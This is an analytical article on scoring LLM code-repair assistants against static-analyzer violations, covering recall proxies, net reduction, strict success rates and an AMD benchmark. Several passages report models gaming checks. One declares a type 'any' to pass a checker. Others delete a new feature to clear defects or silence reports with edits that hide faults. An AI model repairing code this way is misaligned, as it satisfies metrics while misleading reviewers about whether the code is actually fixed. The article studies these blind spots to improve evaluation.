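# Offline evaluation of LLM code-repair assistants without precision labels: recall proxies, regression counts and their blind spots

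## Static analysis, repair assistants and the missing labels

A static analyzer is a program that checks source code against a set of rules without running it. In a book chapter on its own practice, Google lists typical catches such as constant expressions that overflow, tests that never run, and format strings that would crash a logging statement. Analyzers also enforce naming conventions and other house style rules. A report that code breaks a rule is called a violation, though vendors and researchers also use alert, warning, flag or finding. In *CodeCureAgent*, Joos, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) ran the analyzer SonarQube on 132 open-source Java projects and got 95,083 violations.

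A repair assistant passes this backlog to a large language model (LLM), which proposes code edits meant to remove the violations. The easiest way to test the assistant is to run the analyzer before and after the edits and compare the violation counts, since nobody has to read any code. But a fair number of violations need no edit, and the counts alone cannot distinguish a needed repair from an edit that no one should have made.

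### What an analyzer reports

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings*, define a violation as a file, a line and a kind of rule. Most analyzers attach more information. In *Grounded AI for Code Review*, the AMD engineers Mandal and Jiang (2025) use Coverity for C and C++ code, which adds a description, a severity and a suggested remedy. SonarQube sorts its rules into bugs, vulnerabilities, security hotspots and "code smells", meaning code that works but is hard to maintain. Code smells made up 95.4% of the violations that Joos and colleagues collected, and vulnerabilities 0.1%, so the total count can fall sharply while security barely changes.

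Here is a shortened version of one of their cases, from the Java project Nukkit:

```java
@Value
class EnchantOptionData {
    private final String enchantName;  // violation of rule S1068
}

// elsewhere in the same file
options.add(new EnchantOptionData(enchantName));
```

SonarQube reports a violation of rule S1068, "Unused 'private' fields should be removed", at the line that declares `enchantName`. The documented fix is to delete the field, which seems sound because no code written inside the class reads it.

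Deleting the field breaks the example because of `@Value`, an annotation from Lombok, a library that generates routine Java code. According to Project Lombok's *@Value* documentation, the annotation gives the class a constructor that takes its fields as arguments. The last line of the example calls that constructor. Without the field, the constructor has one fewer parameter, so the call no longer compiles.

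This violation is a false positive, a report where nothing needs fixing. *Understanding and Detecting Annotation-Induced Faults of Static Analyzers* (2024) collected 246 issues in which annotations caused faults in one of six analyzers, 128 of them in SonarQube. In the Sonar forum thread *SonarQube + lombok says removed unused private field*, a respondent promised a fix in version 10.6 and advised users to mark the reports as false positives until then. In another thread, *Lombok*, a user of version 2025.1.3 was still getting the same report.

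In some versions, Sonar exempted every class that uses Lombok, and got the opposite complaint. In *Sonarqube doesn't report unused fields with lombok*, the user posuhov posted a Lombok class with a field that really was unused and asked why the analyzer had missed it. Sonar replied that the exemption avoids false positives but causes false negatives, real problems that the analyzer fails to report.

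No amount of engineering can remove every error of this sort. SonarSource, the maker of SonarQube, distinguishes rules about a program's form, such as whether it uses `goto`, from rules about its behaviour, such as whether a string can ever be empty. Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can correctly answer a non-trivial question about behaviour for every possible program. An analyzer that always answers such a question must therefore get some programs wrong, and its designers can only choose which way it errs. The Lombok error was avoidable, because the generated constructor follows fixed rules that an analyzer could take into account, but this version of SonarQube did not.

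### Suppression and dismissal

A developer who judges that a violation needs no repair can suppress it in the code with a comment, annotation or setting that stops the analyzer from reporting it but doesn't change the program's behavior. For Java, SonarQube accepts the comment `//NOSONAR`, which suppresses every rule on its line, or a `@SuppressWarnings` annotation, which suppresses a named rule across a whole method or class. The annotation is riskier because it also covers code added later. Hu and colleagues traced 1,537 suppressions through the histories of Python projects and found 59 that had probably hidden later violations by accident, with at least 184 violations hidden in total.

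A dismissal is a developer's decision not to act on a violation or a suggested fix. When a developer dismisses an alert on GitHub, the service leaves the code unchanged, closes the alert, records the reason and does not raise the alert again for the same code. A dismissed alert is not necessarily a false positive. GitHub's *Resolving code scanning alerts* lists two other reasons for dismissal: the faulty code runs only in tests, or the repair would take more effort than it is worth. GitHub's *Code scanning adds a mitigated alert dismissal reason* (2026) introduced a third, for a vulnerability that the analyzer correctly identified and that remains in the code while a firewall or network policy contains the risk.

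### The repair loop

Repair assistants differ in detail, but most follow roughly this sequence:

1. Run the analyzer on the original code and store its violations. Their number is the pre count.
2. Build a prompt from one violation. For Copilot Autofix, GitHub's assistant, the prompt contains the alert itself, short snippets around every code location involved, the first ten or so lines of each affected file and the help text for the rule, as GitHub's *What is an Application Card?* sets out.
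3. Send the prompt to the model and apply the edit that comes back.
4. Rebuild the program.
5. Run the analyzer again. The number of violations now is the post count.
6. If the build fails, the violation is still there or a new one has appeared, add the error to the prompt and try again.

Many systems also run the project's tests before they accept an edit. GitHub's *Agentic autofix for code scanning alerts in public preview* (2026) describes a shipped version of the loop, in which an agent explores the codebase, proposes a fix, reruns the analyzer CodeQL, revises the fix if necessary and then opens a draft pull request (a proposed change) for a person to review. According to GitHub's *About autofix for code scanning*, the agent reruns only one standard suite of CodeQL queries, so it cannot confirm a fix for an alert that came from a customer's own query.

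An evaluation's oracle is whatever it uses to decide that an outcome is right. The compiler, the analyzer and the test suite can all serve as automatic oracles in the loop. Joos and colleagues call an edit that passes all three a plausible fix, but a plausible fix may not be correct. In their evaluation, 96.8% of 1,000 violations got a plausible fix, while hand inspection of 291 confirmed a correct fix for 86.3% of those.

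Suppose an assistant accepts the Lombok violation as correct. If it deletes only the field, the build fails and the loop rejects the edit. If it also deletes the argument in the constructor call, the program may well build, with both the violation and the name removed. If another library reads the object's fields at run time to write them to a file, the output will lack the name, and only a test that looks for it will fail. The right answer here is a `//NOSONAR` comment, which also removes the violation but changes nothing else. The analyzer reports one violation before and none after, whether the assistant adds the comment or deletes the field and argument.

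### Precision and recall

Two standard measures describe how far to trust a detector. Take 1,000 places in a program that an analyzer checks, with invented counts:

| | Real problem | No real problem | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Analyzer reports a violation | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Analyzer reports nothing | 40 | 860 | 900 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of reports that are real, here 80 / (80 + 20) = 0.80. Recall is the share of real problems that the analyzer reports, here 80 / (80 + 40) ≈ 0.67. *Self-Evolving Static Analysis via LLM Pseudo-Labeling* (2026) could compute both measures because its benchmark came with labels for 452 vulnerable and 778 safe test cases.

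Without labels, an analyzer's output gives only the top row's total of 100. To split it into 80 and 20, someone must judge each violation. The 40 in the second row is harder to get because someone must find problems that the analyzer did not report. Researchers call a complete answer key of this sort ground truth.

*A Critical Comparison on Six Static Analysis Tools* (2021) reported precision for each tool by manually judging a sample of violations, but left out recall because there was no comprehensive ground truth. *Automated Customized Bug-Benchmark Generation* (2019) addressed this problem by planting bugs, so that the location and type of each planted bug were known. Evaluators usually still need handmade heuristics to match an analyzer's reports to the planted bugs, because a tool may reasonably report the same bug at a different line.

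### Alert precision, fix precision and acceptance

"Precision" has a second ambiguity when an assistant edits code, because it can mean the share of reported violations that are real or the share of repairs that are correct. People often use a third rate, based on developers' behaviour, as a stand-in for both.

| Quantity | What it measures | Label needed | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
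| Alert precision | Share of violations that are real problems | Real or false, for each violation | A developer who knows the code; the maker of a benchmark with planted bugs |
| Fix precision | Share of proposed edits that are correct and needed | Right or wrong, for each edit | A reviewer who reads the edit in context; tests and exploits, in part |
| Acceptance rate | Share of suggestions that developers adopt | Accepted or not, for each suggestion shown | Only the developers who received the suggestions |

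The three can differ in any direction. Google gives the example of a warning about dead code, which is code that nothing calls. The warning may be correct but the fix wrong, because a developer who responds by adding a call sets untested and possibly buggy code running.

Developers can likewise accept an alert that was wrong. One of Google's Java checks flags calls to a hash-table method named `contains`, because the method looks up a value and the programmer may have meant to look up a key. Even when the programmer did mean the value, the suggested replacement, `containsValue`, is clearer, and a developer may accept it. Google therefore counts an "effective false positive" only when the developer takes no positive action after seeing the report. This is a sensible measure of whether a tool is worth people's time, but it also counts real faults that developers failed to understand and ignored.

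Developers don't always act on good advice. Luo, Mukherjee and colleagues give the example of warnings about weak cryptographic algorithms in *Long-term Static Analysis Rule Quality Monitoring Using True Negatives*. Replacing the algorithm in one program can stop it from exchanging data with another program that expects the old one, so a developer may put off the change for weeks without doubting the warning.

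Of the three, alert precision probably matters most to whether developers keep using the analyzer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) names false positives as a main reason they ignore or abandon analyzers. Alert precision also requires labels that are hard to produce, especially for false alarms. A single execution that triggers a bug is enough to confirm it, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) points out, but calling a warning false means asserting that no feasible execution will trigger the bug. That paper's sample of 200 warnings from Android kernel drivers contained 40 confirmed bugs and 160 false alarms, an alert precision of 20%. Its method also found a confirmed vulnerability that manual review had missed, so human labels are good evidence but can still be wrong.

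### Why offline tests lack the labels

An offline test replays stored code through the repair loop with no developer present, so it cannot measure the acceptance rate. Mandal and Jiang explain that their system posts suggestions for people to accept or dismiss in daily use, but applies every edit automatically in the offline version. Because nobody accepts or dismisses the offline edits, their reported scores omit precision.

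The other two rates do not strictly need a live developer, since a reviewer could judge the violations and edits afterwards. But they do need time from people who understand the code, which is rarely available at industrial scale. Luo and colleagues at Amazon call precision and recall infeasible on industrial code for lack of ground truth. Academic work often doesn't report them either. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), a survey of 246 static analyzers for security, found 126 papers that measured running time and only 19 that reported an F-score, which combines precision and recall. It suggests missing ground truth as a possible cause. Training a classifier to supply the labels does little to solve the problem, because the classifier needs labelled examples too. *Trusting the Tool* adds that earlier classifiers of this kind had benefited from data leakage, where information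 about the test answers gets into the training data.

GitHub's test harness for Copilot Autofix shows fairly well what an evaluator can do at scale. It holds more than 2,300 alerts from public repositories, all in code that has tests. GitHub merges each suggested edit unaltered, then checks whether the alert has gone, whether new alerts or syntax errors have appeared and whether any test output has changed. These checks can all be automated, but they don't cover whether the alert deserved a fix. GitHub also spot-checks many of the passing suggestions by hand to assess the quality of the edits.

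## How the before-and-after scores are calculated

Before-and-after scores start from separate pre and post counts for each rule. Here is an invented program that an analyzer checks against four rules.

| Rule | Pre | Post | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 10 | 4 | −6 |
| B | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| C | 0 | 2 | +2 |
| D | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Total | 13 | 9 | −4 |

The total falls from 13 to 9, so the code looks cleaner, but B gets slightly worse and C has problems for the first time. An evaluator can report this as an improvement of 31%, 46% or 54%, depending on how the score counts B and C.

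### Six scores from the same counts

The six scores below follow the definitions that Mandal and Jiang give for their offline test. The sign Σ means a sum over rules.

| Score | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---:|
| Reduction | Σ(pre − post) / Σ pre, using only rules with pre > 0 | 6/13 ≈ 0.46 |
| Net reduction | Σ(pre − post) / Σ pre, using all rules | 4/13 ≈ 0.31 |
| Fraction of rules covered | rules with pre > 0 whose count fell / rules with pre > 0 | 2/3 ≈ 0.67 |
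| Fraction of rules introduced or increased | rules whose count rose / all rules seen before or after | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| Weighted recall proxy | Σ max(pre − post, 0) / Σ pre | 7/13 ≈ 0.54 |
| Macro recall proxy | mean of max(pre − post, 0) / pre, over rules with pre > 0 | 1.6/3 ≈ 0.53 |

Reduction and net reduction differ only in whether they count rule C. Reduction excludes C because C had no violations before the repair, so its two new violations don't lower the score. B's extra violation does lower it, because B already had violations. Net reduction counts all three new violations.

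Both fractions count rules, regardless of how many violations each rule has. Rule A would count as covered even if the assistant had removed only one of its ten violations, and the fraction introduced or increased would stay at 0.50 even if rule C had gone from 0 to 200 violations.

A recall proxy is the share of pre-existing violations that are gone after the edit. It stands in for true recall, which an evaluator cannot calculate without labels. The weighted version pools all violations, so rule A, with ten of the thirteen, largely determines the score. The macro version calculates a rate for each rule and averages them, so rule D's single violation counts as much as rule A's ten.

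Both proxies depend on how B's increase is counted, which a definition in words can easily leave unspecified. In the table, the increase counts as zero progress, so the macro proxy is (0.6 + 0 + 1) / 3 ≈ 0.53. If it counts as negative progress instead, B contributes −0.5 and the macro proxy drops to 0.37, while the weighted proxy drops from 7/13 to 6/13, which makes it identical to reduction. Mandal and Jiang report different values for reduction and the weighted proxy throughout their results, so they probably count increases as zero.

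I don't think either choice is clearly right. Counting increases as zero hides harm to existing rules, but counting them as negative gives rare rules a very large influence on the average. For example, a rule that goes from one violation to six scores −5, which cancels out five other rules that the assistant cleaned completely.

### Denominators and averages

The choice of denominator mattered just as much before LLMs became the main tool for this work. Etemadi, Harrand and colleagues (2021) built *Sorald*, which repairs SonarQube violations with fixed templates, and tested it on ten rules in 161 Java projects. SonarQube reported 1,759 violations of those rules, but Sorald attempted only the 1,307 that its templates could handle. For instance, one rule forbids `toString()` and `clone()` to return null. A template can replace the null in `toString()` with an empty string, but it can't construct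 the object that `clone()` should return, so Sorald skipped the `clone()` cases.

The paper then computes two success ratios with the same numerator:

- fixed share of attempted violations = (before − after) / attempted = 852 / 1,307 ≈ 65%
- fixed share of detected violations = (before − after) / detected = 852 / 1,759 ≈ 48%

For the same repairs, the success rate is 17 percentage points higher when the denominator excludes targets the tool did not attempt. An assistant that chooses its own targets can raise the rate calculated this way by attempting fewer of them.

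Sorald's results also show how much a pooled rate can differ from an average over rules. Pooling all 1,759 violations gives the 48% above, while averaging the ten per-rule rates gives about 72%. One rule, about files and other resources that a program opens but never closes, accounted for 782 of the violations, and Sorald fixed 34 of them. Some other rules had only one or two violations in the whole collection, and Sorald fixed them all. The pooled rate is the one to use for predicting how much of a backlog will disappear. The average is closer to a measure of how many kinds of violation the tool can handle, but it gives a lot of weight to rules with very few violations.

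The same problem arises with files. Suppose an assistant takes one file from 100 violations to 50 and another from 1 to 0. The average of the two reductions is 75%, while the pooled reduction is 51/101, or about 50%. *LintEval* (2026), a benchmark in which LLMs clean up files using an analyzer's alerts, pools the counts so that files with few alerts do not distort the mean. But pooling also means that a few files with many alerts can largely determine the result.

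### Removals and additions that cancel

All of these formulas use differences between counts, which don't show how many violations the assistant removed and how many it added. Rule A's count fell from 10 to 4, but the assistant may have removed six violations and added none, or removed all ten and added four new ones elsewhere.

It is possible to work out how much room this leaves. For each rule, the assistant cannot have removed more violations than existed before, or introduced more than exist now:

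| Rule | Pre → post | Removed | Introduced |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| A | 10 → 4 | 6 to 10 | 0 to 4 |
| B | 2 → 3 | 0 to 2 | 1 to 3 |
| C | 0 → 2 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 1 → 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 13 → 9 | 7 to 13 | 3 to 9 |

Net reduction is 4/13 at either end of the range, whether the assistant removed 7 violations and introduced 3 or removed all 13 and introduced 9. The weighted proxy of 7/13 is the minimum share of the original violations that the assistant removed, and it may have removed all of them.

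Sorald's numerator has the same weakness. The paper's 852 "fixed violations" are the total before repair minus the total after, so a repair that removed one violation and created another would not change the count. This is probably a minor problem for a template that swaps one method call for another, but an LLM that rewrites a whole function has many more opportunities to fix one violation and introduce another.

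*LintEval* separates the two directions. It counts the original alerts that disappeared and the new alerts that appeared, and divides both by the number of original alerts. Its headline score is then

reduction = fixed share − new share.

Publishing the two shares separately would distinguish 7/13 − 3/13 from 13/13 − 9/13, which both equal 4/13. The evaluator has to recognise an old violation after its line number changes, so *LintEval* compares the rule and the message text.

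*LintEval* calculates reduction only over files that still work when it runs them after the edit, so an assistant gets no credit for cleaning code that it broke. But an assistant that breaks nine files out of ten and perfectly cleans the tenth still has a reduction of 100%. Reduction is therefore meaningful only alongside the pass rate, which *LintEval* computes over all files.

Another way to keep fixes and breakages from cancelling out is to count every change in either direction. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (2026) studies LLMs that repeatedly repair infrastructure code, the files that describe an organisation's servers and networks. One of its measures, check volatility, counts the security checks that appear for the first time, disappear, or switch between pass and fail. If a round of repair fixes five checks and breaks five others, the net change is zero and the volatility is 10. Volatility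 can therefore reveal an unstable repair loop that the net change would hide, but a round that fixed ten checks and broke none would also score 10.

### One new violation or twenty

Evaluators can't divide by a pre count of zero, so they need a special rule for code that started with no violations. In Mandal and Jiang's breakdown by severity, an item that had no violations before the edit and has some afterwards gets an introduction score of 1.0, whether it has one new violation or twenty.

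The ordinary formula divides the reduction in violations by the starting count, so adding the same number of violations lowers the score more when the code started with fewer. An item that goes from 20 violations to 40 scores (20 − 40) / 20 = −1, while an item that goes from 1 to 21 scores (1 − 21) / 1 = −20, even though the assistant added twenty violations to each. An average of these scores therefore partly measures how clean the code was at the start.

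Many measures of harm record only whether anything went wrong. *Does Fixing Break Security?* reports the share of repair scenarios, and of individual steps, with at least one regression. These rates are easy to interpret, but they don't measure how much damage each regression did. The scenario rate also grows with the number of steps, even if the quality of the edits stays the same. If every step had an independent 10% chance of causing a regression, a one-step scenario would go wrong 10% of the time and a five-step scenario 41% of the time.

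*Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) tests a pipeline that scans newly generated code and has an LLM repair it. The paper uses a narrower definition of harm, in which a repair counts as introducing a vulnerability only if it adds a type of finding that the earlier scan did not contain. If the code already had one database query open to attack and the repair adds another of the same type, the rate does not change.

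Its main verdict is "pass" if the analyzers report nothing after the repair, "partial" if they report fewer findings than the baseline, and "fail" otherwise. The baseline is the average number of findings, over repeated runs, in the code that the model first wrote for that prompt. If the average is three and a run starts with one finding, a repair that leaves two findings counts as "partial", although the code got worse. The baseline is a reasonable reference point for comparing whole pipelines, but it can't show whether a particular edit helped.

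### Code that was clean before and after

Mandal and Jiang exclude items with no violations before or after the edit so that trivial cases don't inflate apparent effectiveness. This is reasonable for reduction, because 0/0 is undefined and an assistant shouldn't get credit when there was nothing to remove.

Leaving these items out of a measure of harm is a mistake, because the harm rate must be calculated over all the clean items, including those the assistant didn't damage. If an assistant adds violations to five of 100 clean pieces of code and does no damage to the other 95, its harm rate on clean code is 5%. If the 95 are dropped, each of the remaining five has an introduction score of 1.0, so the average is 1.0. A second assistant that damages 50 of the 100 would also average 1.0, although its harm rate is 50%.

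Including clean items in a general success score can inflate it. Under the verdict rule in *Securing AI-Generated Code*, code with no findings after the repair passes even if it had none before, so an assistant can earn passes without fixing anything.

A better design scores clean code separately. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, planted defects in 25 pull requests and left another five correct. Three Claude models, working alone and told to review each change and fix any problems, usually edited the correct code. A commercial checker made by Wynter's company reported nothing to act on in these five, and when the models received its findings instead, they made no code edits. An evaluation that discards items with zero violations before and after would miss most of this difference, because an unnecessary edit may not break any rule.

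### Strict success for each item

An evaluator can score each repair as pass or fail instead of adding up violations. A repair passes only if the target violation disappears and no new ones appear, so a partial improvement gets no credit, and fixes in one file cannot offset new violations in another.

*Copilot Evaluation Harness* (Agarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2024) used a fix rate of this kind to test coding assistants in Microsoft's Visual Studio Code editor. The harness gives the model a file and one analyzer warning, inserts the model's fix and runs the analyzer again. The models are now old, but the method still shows how much the exact wording of a success criterion matters, because the paper states its criterion in two ways.

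In its list of metrics, a fix succeeds if the warning has gone and the edit has introduced no other errors. In its account of how the test cases work, the fix must keep the syntax correct and strictly reduce the number of warnings. The paper's reason for requiring a strict decrease is that a model might swap one problem for another, and both versions do reject a one-for-one swap. They come apart on other edits. Take a file with five warnings:

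| Edit | Warnings after | Target gone, nothing new | Strict decrease |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Removes the target, adds one | 5 | fail | fail |
| Removes the target and one other, adds one | 4 | fail | pass |
| Leaves the target, removes a different one | 4 | fail | pass |
| Removes only the target | 4 | pass | pass |

The strict decrease is still a net count, only applied to one file at a time, so cancellation comes back in.

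In the published results, GPT-4 fixed 74% of the Python cases, GPT-3.5 68% and Code Llama 39%. In C#, GPT-3.5 fixed 65% and GPT-4 58%. Agarwal and colleagues looked at cases where the weaker model passed and the stronger one failed. In their TypeScript example, the checker flagged a variable that had no declared type and so defaulted to `any`, which accepts every kind of value. GPT-3.5 passed by declaring the type as `any`, which satisfied the checker without changing what the program does. GPT-4 tried a more specific type that was not valid there, and failed. Agarwal and colleagues saw this pattern frequently. GPT-3.5's edit is close to a suppression, but the strict score counted it as a fix and counted GPT-4's more ambitious attempt at a proper fix as a failure.

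Patcas and Motogna use a stricter standard in their comparison of six LLMs on SonarQube issues. Their Static Repair Success Rate is the proportion of syntactically valid repairs that resolve all the original issues and introduce no new ones. Counted as a single repair, the four-rule program at the start would fail, even though six rule A violations disappeared.

This rate is not interchangeable with the Copilot harness's fix rate, although both are strict. The harness targets one issue at a time, whereas Patcas and Motogna require every original issue to be removed. Suppose an assistant removes each violation with probability 0.9, independently of the others, and never adds one. Under the stricter requirement, the same assistant will succeed on 90% of repairs that involve one violation but only about 35% of those that involve ten (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). The denominators also differ, because the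 harness counts broken syntax as a failed fix, while a rate calculated over syntactically valid repairs excludes those failures.

Patcas and Motogna also report ordinary reductions in SonarQube issues, which averaged about 36% across all models and projects. The best result on a single project was 71.54%, from Grok 3. A 36% reduction is compatible with almost any strict success rate up to about that level. If every function had the same number of issues, an assistant could reach a 36% reduction by fixing every issue in 36% of the functions and none in the rest, for a strict rate of 36%. It could also fix about 36% of the issues in each function, for a strict rate of zero.

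### Two assistants that change places

The two kinds of score can rank the same assistants in opposite orders. For example, two hypothetical assistants receive the same ten files, each containing four violations. Assistant X removes all 40 violations but introduces one new violation in each of nine files. Assistant Y leaves six files with no violations and doesn't change the other four.

| | Assistant X | Assistant Y |
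|---|---:|---:|
| Violations before | 40 | 40 |
| Removed | 40 | 24 |
| Introduced | 9 | 0 |
| Violations after | 9 | 16 |
| Net reduction | 31/40 ≈ 78% | 24/40 = 60% |
| Files fully cleaned with nothing new | 1/10 = 10% | 6/10 = 60% |

X scores clearly higher on net reduction, and Y leads by even more on strict success. A team that has to approve every file by hand has reason to prefer Y, which produces six files in which the analyzer finds no violations and leaves four unchanged, while X introduces a new violation in each of nine files. But if the original violations were memory errors and the new ones are badly named variables, X is much better. Neither score reflects this difference unless the evaluator breaks it down by severity.

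In real data the reversal can be less dramatic. Wynter scored each run in two ways, neither of them a net count. The looser measure required only that the planted defects be gone. On that measure, the largest model working alone, Claude Fable 5.1, beat the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 80% to 72%. The stricter measure also required the non-test files added by the pull request to still exist and contain code. Fable then scored 45% and Sonnet 47%. The difference was three runs in 125, effectively a tie, but Fable's eight-point lead was gone. Fable had cleared the defects by removing the new feature in 44 runs, and Sonnet had done so in 31. Those deletions would have improved a violation count too, since an analyzer reports nothing in a file that no longer exists.

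## A replay benchmark that reports recall proxies without precision

Mandal and Jiang defined the six scores to test a code-review assistant at the chip maker AMD. For each violation that Coverity reports in a pull request, the assistant collects the surrounding code, asks a language model to explain the problem and suggest a fix, and posts the answer as a comment. The model is a compressed version of Qwen2.5-Coder, which anyone can download. It runs on a single AMD graphics processor, so source code stays inside the company.

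The October 2025 paper compares this local model with two commercial ones, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4o. According to its abstract, the local system achieves "competitive violation reduction and lower violation rates". The scores partly support this, but whether the local model introduces fewer violations depends on whether one counts rules or violations.

### From ten repositories to 314 hunks

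The benchmark draws on ten C and C++ repositories with about 600,000 lines of code between them. Seven are open source and include cryptography, compression and embedded utilities. Two are internal forks, and one is a component that exists only inside the company. Mandal and Jiang did not replay historical pull requests from these projects. They generated 100 synthetic ones with a script that works roughly like this:

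1. Check out each repository at a fixed commit.
2. Choose places to edit, some with existing violations and some without.
3. Make a controlled edit there, such as adding or removing a pattern that breaks a rule, changing the control flow or altering a constant.
4. Rebuild the program, run the analyzer and record which rules' counts changed.
5. Cut the changes into hunks. A hunk is one unbroken block of changed lines, together with the violations that belong to it.

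The 100 pull requests yield 314 hunks. The script records the commit, the analyzer version and the random seed at every step. AMD can therefore regenerate the same benchmark, though outsiders could rebuild only the open-source part.

For each hunk in turn, the test harness sets up a clean workspace, extracts context, builds the prompt and calls the model. It then applies the patch, rebuilds the program, runs Coverity again and compares the counts for each rule. Because the harness applies every patch without a developer's approval, Mandal and Jiang describe the results as an upper bound on capability.

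The script's edits could have supplied some of the missing labels. When the script inserts a pattern known to break a rule, the evaluators know that the resulting violation is genuine, as in a benchmark with planted bugs. But the published scores pool these violations with those already in the code, which nobody had labeled. Planted violations may also be easier to remove than natural ones, since a model only has to restore the original line.

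### What it means to break a MISRA rule

The benchmark relies heavily on MISRA C and MISRA C++, coding standards for software in cars and other critical systems. Under the MISRA consortium's *MISRA Compliance* (MISRA, 2020), code may never violate a mandatory guideline, and may violate a required one only with a deviation, which is a documented and approved exception. Violating an advisory guideline does not require a deviation.

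MISRA also distinguishes four kinds of message from a checking tool: a correct report of a violation, a report of a possible violation, a false report, and a report of a real issue that breaks no guideline. Only the first kind calls for a code change by default. For the others, changing the code is sometimes the quickest way to remove the message, but the right response may be to explain in writing why the code should stay as it is. The AMD harness gives no credit for such an explanation because it doesn't reduce the violation count.

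Possible violations are common enough to matter. *Coding Guidelines and Undecidability* (2022) counts 37 undecidable rules among the 158 in a recent edition of MISRA C:2012, meaning that no tool can always determine whether a program complies. Of the 37, 33 are mandatory or required. One such rule forbids reading a local variable before it has a value. This is a variation on MISRA's own example:

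```c
extern void read_sensor(uint16_t *out);

uint16_t current_speed(void)
{
    uint16_t speed;        // no value yet
    read_sensor(&speed);   // may or may not set it
    return speed;
}
```

An analyzer run on this file alone can't determine whether `read_sensor` always sets `speed`. A model can clear the report by writing `uint16_t speed = 0;`. This edit is harmless if `read_sensor` always sets the variable, since the report was then false. But if `read_sensor` doesn't set it when the sensor fails, the function now returns a plausible speed of zero, and the fault is harder to notice than before. The harness records one violation removed in both cases.

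Even a correct edit carries some risk. MISRA advises that, for code with a proven track record, the risk of introducing a defect may outweigh the benefit of making the code compliant. An evaluation that applies every patch automatically and reports only rule counts does not account for this risk.

A newer study, *Generation and Verification* (2026), shows that rule counts can be a poor measure of what the rules are meant to achieve. Its custom checkers flagged fewer rule violations in C code written by language models than in code that engineers at the automotive supplier AUMOVIO had shipped in production vehicles. The human C code averaged 2.45 coding-pattern violations per function. The paper argues that the models use constructs the checkers recognise, sometimes redundantly, and that the extra branches take up memory and complicate timing analysis. It does not conclude that the models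 write safer C. In C++, the human code had the fewest coding-pattern violations. The AMD scores are probably less affected by this problem because Coverity analyses programs in much more depth than pattern checkers do, but they have no independent check that would detect it.

### The results

Mandal and Jiang tested each model with three kinds of prompt. One contained structured code context but not the analyzer's report, one contained the report but not the context, and one contained both.

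| Model | Prompt | Reduction | Net reduction | Weighted proxy | Macro proxy | Rules covered | Rules introduced or increased |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.5 | Context only | 0.127 | 0.066 | 0.145 | 0.233 | 0.632 | 0.500 |
| Claude 3.5 | Report only | 0.471 | 0.305 | 0.593 | 0.644 | 0.904 | 0.456 |
| Claude 3.5 | Both | 0.482 | 0.290 | 0.617 | 0.635 | 0.897 | 0.471 |
| GPT-4o | Context only | 0.183 | 0.112 | 0.203 | 0.287 | 0.662 | 0.515 |
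| GPT-4o | Report only | 0.408 | 0.284 | 0.493 | 0.505 | 0.824 | 0.537 |
| GPT-4o | Both | 0.456 | 0.285 | 0.576 | 0.572 | 0.882 | 0.603 |
| Qwen2.5 | Context only | 0.095 | 0.005 | 0.112 | 0.201 | 0.574 | 0.581 |
| Qwen2.5 | Report only | 0.332 | 0.192 | 0.409 | 0.448 | 0.794 | 0.574 |
| Qwen2.5 | Both | 0.410 | 0.276 | 0.493 | 0.446 | 0.772 | 0.596 |

The original table labels the local model "23b" (23 billion parameters), but the paper's text gives 32 billion. The label is almost certainly a mistake, because the *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024) lists six sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion, and none is 23 billion.

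With the full prompt, the three net reductions are nearly equal, at 0.290, 0.285 and 0.276, so by this measure the local model is competitive, as claimed. The claim is weaker on the recall proxies, where Qwen trails Claude by 12 percentage points with equal weight per violation and by 19 with equal weight per rule. The gap is much smaller in net reduction because Qwen adds fewer violations, which the table doesn't show directly.

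### Withholding the analyzer's report

The report made by far the largest difference. Without it, the weighted proxy fell by 65% to 77%, from 0.617 to 0.145 for Claude, from 0.576 to 0.203 for GPT-4o and from 0.493 to 0.112 for Qwen. Qwen's net reduction fell to 0.005, so the code had almost as many violations after its edits as before.

Part of this drop results from the test's design. The report lists the violations that the harness later counts, so a model without it isn't told which violations affect its score. A model that repaired a real bug Coverity had missed would get no credit.

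However, the benefit of a report doesn't seem to be only an artefact of the scoring, because Wynter judged repairs with a scorer separate from its own checker. It then confirmed that the code still compiled and kept its feature. When the models received the checker's findings, the share of successful runs rose from 26% to 69% for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 46% to 90% for Sonnet 5.5 and from 45% to 93% for Fable 5.1. Wynter has a commercial interest in the result, and the models received different instructions in the two conditions, so the exact gains may not carry over to other tools.

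The paper makes a broader claim that a local model given the report and the context can match the commercial systems companies usually deploy, which review code without them. Every row in the AMD table includes the report, the context or both, so the table can't test this directly. The closest comparison is between Qwen with the full prompt, which has a net reduction of 0.276, and the commercial models without the report, which have 0.066 and 0.112. This supports the claim, at least for violations that Coverity can find. The rows where Claude and GPT-4o also get the full prompt don't test it, because those models are then grounded too.

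### Adding code context

Mandal and Jiang write that grounded prompts "consistently improve recall proxies" and improve net reduction. Adding context to the report raised the weighted proxy for all three models, but the macro proxy rose only for GPT-4o, from 0.505 to 0.572. It fell from 0.644 to 0.635 for Claude and from 0.448 to 0.446 for Qwen, and both models also reduced violations of slightly fewer rules. Net reduction improved from 0.192 to 0.276 for Qwen, the paper's example, but barely changed for GPT-4o and worsened slightly for Claude.

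The two measures differ because the weighted proxy counts only decreases in violations, while net reduction subtracts increases from decreases. If both use the same hunks and the same starting total, as their definitions imply, the gap between them is the number of violations added per original violation. The table below gives this gap per 100 original violations.

| Model | Added, report only | Added, report and context | Change in removals with context | Change in net reduction with context |
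|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.5 | 28.8 | 32.7 | +2.4 | −1.5 |
| GPT-4o | 20.9 | 29.1 | +8.3 | +0.1 |
| Qwen2.5 | 21.7 | 21.7 | +8.4 | +8.4 |

With context, GPT-4o removed about eight more violations per 100 but also added about eight more. For Claude, context increased the violations added more than the violations removed. Only Qwen removed more without adding more. All of these numbers are minimums, because a removal and an addition under the same rule can cancel out before either score counts them.

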